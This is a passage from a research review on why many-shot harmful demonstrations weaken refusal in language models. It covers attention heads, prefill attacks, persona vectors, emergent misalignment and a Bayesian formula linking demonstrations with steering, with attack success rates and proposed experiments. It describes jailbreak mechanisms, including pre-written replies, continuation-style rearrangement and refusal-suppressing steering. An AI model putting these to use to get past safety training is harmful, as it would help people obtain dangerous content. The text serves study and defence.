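*L* is the number of possible labels. In a toy dataset where vegetables were labelled "sport", when the model reached "beet", a high-scoring head attended to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". Halawi and colleagues call such heads false induction heads. Using only the toy data, they picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Zeroing those five closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples, averaged over the 14 real datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the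 examples were correct. Zeroing five random heads had almost no effect. Unlike random heads, the five heads also pushed the output directly towards the false label.

More than 60% of the gap remained. Heads that the score missed may account for some of it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems where every answer is off by one, and found two further groups of heads that help to process false demonstrations. The models split the problem into two steps and learned the second step from the examples. If refusal worked the same way, a model would first compute its usual decision to refuse or comply, then apply a correction learned from the demonstrations.

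None of these experiments involved refusal, and a false label is much easier to copy than a harmful answer because it is a single word already in the prompt. Still, the method of reading predictions layer by layer would be easy to apply to refusal. An experimenter could run one harmful request with and without a hundred harmful demonstrations and check whether refusal is still the top prediction halfway through the network. If it is, and another prediction replaces it only in the late layers, something like a false induction head is a plausible cause.

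### Copying heads and task heads

A later result makes it look less likely that larger models rely mainly on plain copying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that write function vectors, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated up to a fifth of the heads of each kind and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations.

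In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. Ablating induction heads without sparing these had seemed more harmful because heads with high induction scores tend to have fairly high function-vector scores too, so the ablation also removed heads that carry function vectors. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size.

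Yin and Steinhardt think earlier work overrated induction heads mainly because it measured something different, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads do matter for that. They also saw many induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, but never the reverse.

This needn't conflict with the result on false labels. A false induction head has to match "beet" with "tomato", which takes more than finding an earlier copy of the same token, so it already does part of what representing a task requires. Accuracy on word puzzles is also weak evidence about the stock opening of a reply, where literal copying should be strongest. A direct test would ablate induction heads only at the assistant-start tokens, after a long run of harmful demonstrations, and leave the function-vector heads intact. Whether the model complies should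 be measured separately from how much of the demonstrations' format it copies.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

Copying is one form of a more general tendency to continue the given text, which models learn in pretraining. Safety training later teaches them to stop and refuse. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that promote continuation and heads that promote refusal. They used a jailbreak that rearranges the prompt so that a harmful answer looks like a continuation of existing text.

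They first patched single heads between the ordinary prompt and the jailbreak to see which ones changed the model's predictions most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, only a few heads had a large effect, mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. They then zeroed each of these heads in turn, classing it as a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it and as a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

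Multiplying the heads' outputs by five had the opposite effect of removing them. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for Llama-2-7B-Chat on three public sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Unmodified | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

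These are large effects for three heads out of about a thousand, but the method doesn't fully justify the heads' names. Removing any head a model needs to write a fluent answer will lower attack success, so any such head will count as a continuation head. Deng and colleagues partly answer this objection with a decoding method that strengthens safety heads and counteracts continuation heads. On MaliciousInstruct, it cut Llama's attack success rate from 58% to 10%, compared with 53% when they used random heads, and the model's score on a general knowledge test did not fall. The same method lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on an instruction-following test by about 11 points, so the heads evidently have other functions in that model.

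The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models, helping Llama recognise harm but producing the refusal in Qwen. Deng and colleagues asked each model to judge whether an instruction was harmful, accepting it if it was and declining it if it wasn't. Removing the safety heads cut Llama's detection of harmful instructions from 89.0% to 51.5%, while Qwen's stayed at 97.1%. Amplifying Qwen's safety heads fivefold lowered its score to 44.6%, apparently because the model then refused even when the correct reply was to accept.

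Deng and colleagues didn't test demonstrations. A long run of harmful exchanges gives a model plenty to continue, so at least some of the same heads probably take part, but this is a guess until somebody ablates them in a many-shot prompt.

### The first words of the reply

Continuation overrides refusal most clearly when an attacker writes the start of the assistant's reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* located the point where refusal fails under this attack, mostly in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experimenter took a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and added it back over different parts of the reply, counting the pre-written words as part of the reply. Adding it over the first half restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as often as adding it over the whole reply (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6% of cases, even at double strength, and adding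 it only at the first generated position did so in 9%, so refusal fails early in the reply but over more than one token.

Part of that recovery was not specific to the harm direction. In a closely related test, the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases, and random directions of equal size restored it in 14% on average. The experimenter also measured how the model's activations early in the reply differ between a normal refusal and an attacked run, and added this difference during new attacks. The effect was more specific. Refusal rose to 74%, while a random vector of the same size restored none.

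Another experiment blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the pre-written words, and refusal rose from 3% to 24%. When the experiment instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusal was 1%.

Most of the attack's effect comes from the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, not from the pre-written words actively suppressing refusal. The same intervention had a similar effect on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety training and so no trained refusal to suppress. The share of harmful continuations in that model fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control. In the 7B base model it fell from 68% to 30%. Safety training mainly affects what the model does once it stops continuing the harmful text, when the chat model tends to go back to refusing. This recovery of refusal did not replicate cleanly in the 7B chat model,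 where the attack was weaker to begin with.

Unlike demonstrations, which come before the request and can alter everything the model computes about it, the pre-written words in this attack come after the request and can't alter what the model has already computed. Still, demonstrations, like a task vector, may only need to make the first few words of the response compliant, after which ordinary continuation would produce the rest.

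An experimenter could test whether harmful demonstrations influence a reply only through its opening. This would involve taking the openings that a model writes after such demonstrations and putting each one after the same request in a prompt with no demonstrations. If the model completes the answer about as often as it did with the demonstrations, they influence the reply only through the opening. If it goes back to refusing, they must also influence what the model writes after the opening.

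### Harmful examples and a change of character

Copying does not easily explain cases where examples of one kind of bad behaviour lead to a different kind. A persona is the character whose replies a model is predicting. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. After harmful demonstrations, the model may instead predict the reply of a different character who would have given the earlier answers.

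Researchers who favour the persona explanation cite emergent misalignment, which was first seen in fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Afonin and colleagues found that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the model's weights. Their prompts left it unclear whether the harmful content was enough to cause this or whether the model had to interpret it as an assistant's behaviour.

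*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmful answers have the same effect when presented as document excerpts as when presented as an assistant's replies. The researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports, in one format or the other. They then asked it 64 other questions and had a second model judge whether each reply was both coherent and badly misaligned. With document excerpts, less than 1% of replies met both criteria. Presenting the answers as an assistant's replies raised that rate by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. The gap hardly changed when the researchers excluded every question close to money, physical risk or illegality. For example, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model advised cutting off existing friends.

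Financial advice contains nothing about friendship for an induction head to copy, so the model must have picked up something more general, such as "this assistant is reckless". It is harder to say whether that is a character or just a broad task. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to continue in the style shown, the misaligned rate for the finance documents rose from 0% to 68.0%, while safe advice with the same instruction produced no misalignment. They point out that ordinary instruction following would also produce this pattern. They tried to confirm an internal cause by steering, but the result was negative.

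The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap. It picked up the bad behaviour when asked to continue its own earlier turns, but hardly ever when the same text came from a tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, and a range of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model began to refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking instead gets stronger with more examples, so the two effects may have different causes. Liu and colleagues also measured bad answers to harmless questions, which a model could give without becoming more likely to help build a weapon.

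### What fine-tuning suggests about personas

Research on fine-tuning gives more detail about what might change inside the model, though the evidence is mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after descriptions of the speaker as either reckless or careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf extracted a few directions from these differences in each of four subject areas, and the directions from different areas overlapped several hundred times more than chance would predict.

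Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked more than a persona. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, is closer to what demonstrations would have to do. This produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and a random vector of the same size did not. The original model therefore already had a representation that can produce broad misbehaviour through a change in activations alone.

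Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning replaces one character with another. A new character should show up on all kinds of questions, but the fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions closer to the training data, as measured in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Models that were simply told to play an evil character showed no such trend.

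The same measurement would be useful for demonstrations. If their influence on refusal also fades as requests get further from the examples, a narrower learned pattern is more likely. If their influence stays roughly even, a change of character becomes more plausible.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) directly tested whether a persona can override refusal. Zhong and Li gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct system prompts that described either a forthcoming or an evasive assistant. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for each persona, and the difference between the two averages gave them a persona vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes such vectors as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Zhong and Li then added the vector at layer 20 while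 each model read 313 harmful requests.

Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but Zhong and Li classed only 42.2% of the replies as harmful. They classed another 56.2% as degenerate, meaning that the replies neither refused nor gave harmful content and were typically incoherent or off topic. The steered models stayed coherent on 50 harmless questions, so the vector had not made them incoherent in general.

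The persona vector's alignment with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Zhong and Li conclude that the vector can't be working by directly cancelling refusal, but this doesn't follow, because a long vector can have a substantial effect along a direction it barely points in. For example, adding a vector of length 10 with an alignment of −0.18 lowers the refusal component by 1.8. To support their conclusion, they would need to remove the refusal component from the persona vector and show that the rest works just as well.

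They also removed the persona direction again at various layers, to find where it acts on refusal. The table shows refusal rates in percent.

| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Same, removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
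| Same, removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li put most weight on layer 20 in Llama, where removing the vector's direction returned refusal almost to normal. But they had added the vector at that layer immediately before, so the removal largely undid the addition. The layer 18 result is equally uninformative because the vector hadn't been added yet. The later layers are more useful: at layer 22, after the model had processed the vector for two layers, removing its direction still restored most refusals. By layer 24, removing it restored only about half of them in Llama and few in Qwen. Between those layers, the network had turned the persona signal into something that no longer depended on that direction.

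So the added vector causes most of its lasting weakening of refusal within a few layers. This doesn't establish that personas normally act on refusal there, because the vector wasn't present before layer 20. Adding it at layer 10 and repeating the removals would show whether the sensitive layers stay the same or shift with where the vector is added.

Zhong and Li also argue for a late effect because adding the refusal direction back raised refusals only in late layers. Llama's refusal rate rose to 42.8% when the direction was added at layer 22 and to 65.5% when it was added at layers 22 and 24, but stayed at 2.6% when it was added at layer 14. However, the layer-14 replies contained almost no harmful information, averaging 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3, even though a safety classifier flagged nearly all of them as unsafe. The model wasn't complying in the ordinary way, so the layer-14 result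 is weak evidence about where refusal fails.

A more basic problem is that the vector may not represent a persona. The prompts for the evasive character instructed the model to withhold information and refuse, while those for the forthcoming character instructed it to answer in full and not refuse. The difference between them may be little more than "answer" minus "refuse", which is close to the task vector that harmful demonstrations supposedly produce. A better contrast would use two characters who differ in temperament, with no instructions about refusing. It would also help to measure whether harmful demonstrations move activations along this vector at all, which Zhong and Li did not do.

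### A persona as the latent task

The overlap may be more than a flaw in the prompts, because the latent task in the Bayesian account could itself be which character is replying. The same formulas then apply with characters in place of tasks. The refusing Assistant starts with a very high prior, and each harmful reply is evidence for a different character. *PICLe* (2024) uses the same idea to bring out a chosen persona, selecting examples that are much more probable under a model fine-tuned on that persona than under the original model.

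Distinguishing between characters allows finer predictions than positing a single task of "answering harmful requests", because several characters would comply. Suppose there are three: the Assistant, which usually refuses harmful requests; an indiscriminate helper, which answers everything as well as it can; and a malicious character, which wants to do damage. The invented figures below assume priors of 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively. The Assistant answers a harmful request with probability 0.1, and the other two do so with probability 0.8. The malicious character gives dangerous advice on a harmless question with probability 0.5, and the other two do so with probability 0.01.

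| Demonstrations | Assistant | Indiscriminate helper | Malicious character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Two harmful requests answered | 58.4% | 37.8% | 3.8% |
| Four harmful requests answered | 2.1% | 89.0% | 8.9% |
| Two harmless questions, dangerous advice | 28.3% | 0.3% | 71.4% |

When the examples in a prompt show an assistant answering harmful requests, they mostly suggest a persona that helps with whatever it is asked. That persona would still give sensible advice about loneliness, so a model could adopt it under many-shot jailbreaking and show hardly any broad misalignment. Examples that give dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions suggest a malicious persona instead.

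The last row also contains the prediction that distinguishes a persona from a narrow task. The malicious character would usually answer a harmful request, so refusals should drop even after demonstrations that include no harmful requests. A good test would use Liu and colleagues' examples of reckless financial advice, then give the model requests it normally refuses instead of their harmless questions.

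## Whether inferred tasks and activation directions are rival explanations

If the latent task can be a character, a direction in the residual stream might encode the model's running estimate of that task. Harmful demonstrations would raise the estimate, and steering along the direction would change it directly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula. It uses "belief" for the probability that a model gives to a concept, such as a persona, and proposes that demonstrations supply evidence for the concept while steering changes its prior.

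### Deriving the formula

Suppose that the only possibilities are the concept and the model's default behaviour. As in Arora and colleagues' law, the log-odds of the concept are the prior log-odds, *b*, plus the evidence from *N* demonstrations. But where that law gives every demonstration the same weight, Bigelow and colleagues let the weight shrink. They borrowed the power law from many-shot jailbreaking and assumed that the *n*th demonstration is worth *An*^(−α), where *A* is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A model that has already seen fifty examples of a pattern finds the next one unsurprising and learns little from it. The total is approximately

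$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds only 0.05. If α is 0, every demonstration adds the same amount. The power law is an assumption of the formula, so the formula can't explain it.

For steering, they assumed that the log-odds depend linearly on the activation *v* in some layer, as *w*·*v* plus a constant, where *w* is a fixed vector. Steering with strength *m* along a direction *d* replaces *v* with *v* + *md*, which adds *m*(*w*·*d*) to the log-odds. If *a* stands for *w*·*d*, the shift is *am*, whatever the prompt contains. Steering moves the starting point and leaves the value of each demonstration alone, which is why they treat it as a change of prior. The two effects add:

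$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the concept. To recover it from the log-odds *L*, use the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

The model is evenly split when the log-odds are zero. Solving for *N* gives the crossover point, the number of demonstrations at which the concept overtakes the default:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

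This applies when *am* + *b* is negative. Otherwise the model favours the concept before it has seen any examples.

With invented values of *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering comes at 6² = 36 demonstrations. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this to 16, and subtracting 2 raises it to 64. The table shows the probability of the concept in each case.

| Demonstrations | Steering subtracts 2 | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
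|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 36 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The same push of 2 lowers the number of demonstrations needed by 20 in one direction and raises it by 28 in the other, because later demonstrations count for less. This diminishing effect also makes a low prior more protective than it was in Arora and colleagues' law. In the earlier worked example, cutting the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million doubled the number of demonstrations needed. With these values, the same cut quadruples the number, from about 48 to about 191.

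### Testing the formula

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions in each set, so a model couldn't match the persona by always answering "yes". They put between 0 and 128 answered questions in the prompt and steered instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B at 29 strengths. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations between persona-matching answers and the opposite answers.

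For each model and persona, they tested 725 combinations of prompt length and steering strength and averaged the results for each over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted four numbers (*a*, *b*, γ and α) to these averages. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the omitted results from the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover points, it was 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

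The formula also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, though that model needed only a few examples to take up a persona. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with swapped labels for financial news, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show.

The crossover result is more impressive than the correlation. Most combinations of prompt length and steering strength give a probability near 0 or 1, so any S-shaped formula that puts the boundary in roughly the right place will correlate well with the data. Most of the held-out strengths also lay between strengths used in the fit, so the test was mostly of interpolation. A tougher test would add a term that lets the effect of steering depend on the number of demonstrations, and check whether the term's fitted size is close to zero.

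That would also show whether steering changes the model's prior or acts like a batch of extra demonstrations. In the worked example, 20 extra demonstrations raise the log-odds by 2 when the prompt already contains 16, but by less than 1 when it contains 100. A change of prior raises them by 2 in both cases. The good fit favours a change of prior, but only weakly, because after 100 demonstrations the model gives the persona's answer nearly every time, so a difference would be hard to detect.

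### How far the result reaches

None of these tests measured refusal of harmful requests. A model that says "yes" to a callous statement might still decline to explain how to make a weapon. The steering vector, too, came from answers to persona questions, whereas the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

Personality traits may also be an easy case for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same as prompting it on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). A prompt can supply facts about a person that a single vector can't. Complying with a harmful request seems closer to a trait than to an impersonation, since the model already has the knowledge it uses to answer, but nobody has settled this by experiment.

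In the models where steering had a clear effect, it did so at only one or a few layers. In others, including phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect at any layer. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the concept in a non-linear way, or that their method failed to find a usable vector. Later layers can also undo the effect of steering, as Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues found in *Stories in Space* (2026) when they steered a model's ratings of emotions in short stories. Vectors taken from probes did nothing when added at a single layer but worked when added across seven. A failed attempt to steer a model is therefore poor evidence that it has no belief to change.

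The formula also fails at high steering strengths. It predicts near certainty after long runs of examples, but answers drifted back to 50%. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which log-odds change linearly under weak steering and then flatten or collapse as the activation leaves its normal range.

The results for vectors computed from longer prompts are the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a shared belief. If demonstrations push activations along the steering direction, a vector computed after many demonstrations should steer at least as well as one computed from a single question. But when the team scaled the vectors to equal length, those computed after one or more examples were weaker than the one computed without any. They improved slightly as examples accumulated, but their direction had changed abruptly after the first example. Vectors from longer prompts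 were originally longer, so scaling removed one way demonstrations might strengthen them. Even so, the comparison suggests that demonstrations and steering don't move the activation in quite the same direction, much as Mishra and colleagues found for refusal.

A separate team, Berczi, Kim and colleagues, tested the formula on open-ended answers in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler in question-and-answer form. As the number of facts grew, the model claimed to be Hitler more often, following an S-shaped curve with a crossover at about six facts. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on such facts and then showed it examples of an ordinary AI assistant's answers. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two rounds of fine-tuning but only 14% after five, as one would expect if fine-tuning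 had changed *b*. But after one or two rounds, the first four to eight corrective examples made the Hitler persona more likely, which contradicts the formula. The team explains this by saying that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data, and that the model reacted to the format before the content had any effect.

### Reading the belief from activations

If demonstrations and steering change one belief, an experimenter should be able to find it in the activations. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for it with task vectors. They built one vector for each of three personas, then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of up to 128 first-person statements typical of one of them. They described the activation at the end of the prompt as a weighted mixture of the three vectors:

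$$h \approx \mu + \beta_1\theta_1 + \beta_2\theta_2 + \beta_3\theta_3, \qquad \beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3 = 1$$

Here *h* is the activation, μ is its average across personas, each θ is a task vector and each β is its weight. As statements typical of a psychopath were added to the prompt, the weight on the psychopathy vector rose from a third with none to 0.50 after four, 0.73 after 64 and 0.95 after 128. On yes/no questions like those of Bigelow and colleagues, the weight correlated with the log-odds of the persona's answer at 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen2.5-7B.

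On this account, the Bayesian posterior is the weight on the task vector, so the two are parts of one explanation. Yan and colleagues also subtracted the average activation for prompts of the same length, so length alone can't explain the movement. Chen and colleagues' plot of activation drift lacked this control.

Early in the prompt, though, the weights describe very little of the activation. After four statements, the three vectors captured only 5% of what remained after subtracting the average, compared with 72% after 128 statements. The evidence from these chat models is also only observational. The causal test used small transformers trained on artificial data, such as rolls of a biased die, for which the true posterior is known. In these transformers, the weights tracked the posterior, and replacing them with random ones moved the model's predictions towards the mixture given by the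 new weights.

The two papers also differ on what the activation encodes. For Yan and colleagues, the weight approximates the probability itself, while the steering formula needs an activation that is linear in the log-odds. Going from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% each add about 2 to the log-odds, but the first step adds 0.38 to the probability and the second only 0.10. A correlation of 0.92 doesn't show which quantity the activation encodes, since both rise as examples accumulate.

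Both explanations may be wrong over a wide range. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2 infer the parameters of a bell curve from sample numbers. The model's beliefs lay along curved surfaces in activation space, so a straight-line rule is a good approximation only for short steps. Steering in a straight line pushed activations off the surface and also changed other things.

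### Levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as the problem the system solves and why (computational), the procedure it follows (algorithmic) and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (implementational). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a language model's weights and units take the place of neurons.

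Networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2, show why the distinction is useful. Researchers had disagreed about how these networks worked because the circuits differed from one network to the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found one abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. The earlier circuit descriptions could all be correct and compatible with that algorithm.

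The inferred-task account mainly describes what the model computes, while the refusal direction, task vectors and copying heads are candidates for how it does so. Both descriptions could be true of the same event, because a model could implement a rise in the posterior probability of the task "answer the request" by reducing the activation's component along the refusal direction.

So the inferred-task account and the refusal-direction account are not rivals just because one is stated in terms of probabilities and the other in terms of vectors. Accounts of mechanism can still compete with each other. If copying heads produce nearly all of the compliance, the refusal direction produces little of it, whether or not the whole process is described as Bayesian.

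A Bayesian description that fits every mechanism helps explain refusal only if it predicts something that can't be predicted from a list of the mechanism's parts. The crossover point is one such prediction.

### What would make the accounts conflict

The most direct test would vary harmful demonstrations and refusal steering together. Joad and colleagues measured the effect of steering alone. Refusal rates rose with steering strength and then levelled off. The rise was steep for directions taken from safety refusals and more gradual for those taken from refusals of vague questions. In the formula, these directions would have different values of *a*. Nobody seems to have repeated these steering measurements with increasing numbers of harmful demonstrations in the prompt.

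If the formula holds for refusal, a fixed push along the refusal direction should lower the log-odds of complying by the same amount at every prompt length. If it instead lowered them by 3 with no demonstrations and by 0.5 with 64, the demonstrations would have changed how strongly later layers respond to the refusal direction, and it would be wrong to describe the log-odds as a prior plus separate evidence. The experimenter would need to measure token probabilities for each request separately, because average success rates can hide an additive effect.

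Finding that the effects add would not be conclusive. The log-odds between two possible next tokens are the difference between their final scores, and separate parts of the network can each add to those scores. If a copying head raises the score of a compliant opening by 2 and the refusal direction raises the score of a refusal by 3, the two effects add even though the two parts work independently. The equation for a task vector that outweighs refusal had the same additive form.

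Ablation could separate these cases. If the refusal direction carries the belief changed by demonstrations, removing that direction should leave further demonstrations with almost no effect on compliance. If compliance still rises with each demonstration as before, the demonstrations must be acting through something other than that direction. Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama 2 models still responded to a safety prompt, which is a reason to expect the second result. But ablating one direction may not be enough to remove the belief. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five dimensions missed part of what refusal involves in general contexts, so some of the belief could remain in dimensions that were not ablated.

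Models that write out their reasoning complicate the test, because they can store part of the decision in that text. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that reasoning the model had already written partly counteracted refusal steering, and that steering worked better when the model could rewrite its reasoning while being steered. An experimenter who kept the old reasoning in the prompt could mistake its influence for a failure of the formula.

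Whatever the mechanism, the formula does not account for the order of the demonstrations. It depends only on their number, so shuffling them should change nothing, but Dai and Patel found that the most recent ones have much more influence. Discounting older evidence, as in the coin-flip experiments, would fix this but require another fitted parameter.

A single refusal can also have a much larger effect than the formula predicts. With the values in the worked example, removing one of 64 harmful demonstrations lowers the log-odds by only 0.06, but Chen and colleagues restored refusal against long runs of harmful demonstrations by appending one example of a refusal. They attribute this to an unusually large and concentrated gradient from the refusal. Bayes' rule could also explain it, because a character who answers everything would almost never refuse. One refusal is therefore strong evidence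 against that character, while one more harmful answer adds little to what the model has already inferred. The two explanations make different predictions about an example in which a harmless request is refused. On the Bayesian explanation, this example should also restore some refusal, because it would be just as surprising from that character, whereas Chen and colleagues' explanation relies on the example's link to harmful requests.

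## What models take from the examples

Unlike an ordinary prompt, a prompt full of harmful demonstrations is long, contains harmful requests, shows the assistant complying repeatedly, and has replies that share a layout. Any of these features could weaken refusal. In their simplest forms, explanations based on each feature predict different results when an experimenter adds benign demonstrations or changes the order of the demonstrations.

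| Account | Effect of adding benign demonstrations | Effect of moving harmful demonstrations nearer the request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian inference of a task | Almost none, because a refusing assistant answers harmless requests too | None |
| A single task vector for "answer the request" | More compliance | Not specified |
| Refusal direction, shifted by an average over demonstrations | Less compliance | None |
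| Copying earlier replies | More compliance | More compliance, if the heads favour recent text |
| Persona | Less compliance, if good answers count as evidence for the usual Assistant | None, if all evidence counts equally |

### Mixing benign and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel put both kinds of demonstration in the same prompt. With *N*_b benign and *N*_h harmful demonstrations, they compared three hypotheses about *P*, the probability that the model complies with a final harmful request:

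- Total count: *P* depends only on *N*_b + *N*_h, so any compliant reply teaches the model to comply.
- Harmful count: *P* depends only on *N*_h, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing from seeing it done.
- Joint count: *P* depends on both numbers separately. Benign demonstrations may raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

The harmful requests in the demonstrations came from RedTeam-2K, a public collection, and most of the benign ones came from UltraChat, a set of general chatbot conversations. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers to both. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, each cut to 2,000 characters. For the final requests, Dai and Patel used 1,404 harmful requests from HarmBench and two other public test sets, and ran each one with two random selections of demonstrations.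 A classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and every non-refusal counted as compliance, so the rates include some vague or harmless answers.

The first experiment fixed the number of demonstrations, at totals from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, which contradicts the hypothesis that it depends only on the total number of demonstrations. The result was the same when the benign requests were harmless questions that sound dangerous, or rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure and approximate length. These three models were therefore responding to the harm in the requests rather than to their topic or wording.

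The demonstrations had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B throughout. The harmful share had a small but statistically significant effect on its compliance in some UltraChat tests, but not in any test that used the rewrites. Dai and Patel reject the total-count hypothesis for all four models, but the evidence is weak for GPT-OSS-20B.

### Dilution and amplification

To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. They fitted a logistic regression to the results:

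$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of benign demonstrations. It should be zero under the harmful-count hypothesis, positive under amplification and negative under dilution. The last column of the table converts β₂ into the change in the odds of complying when the prompt gains 31 benign demonstrations.

| Model | Compliance without demonstrations | β₂ | *p*-value | Change in odds |
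|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | < 0.001 | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | < 0.001 | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.11 | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 0.011 | +12% |

For Gemma, halving the odds would lower a compliance rate of 50% to 33%. The effect in GPT-OSS-20B is significant but small. A 12% rise in the odds would raise its baseline rate from 10.3% to 11.4%.

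The logarithms in the regression mean that each doubling of the number of demonstrations has about the same effect. The belief formula gives the same pattern in the limiting case where the *n*th demonstration is worth *A*/*n*. Dai and Patel chose this form in advance, so the fit isn't independent evidence for it.

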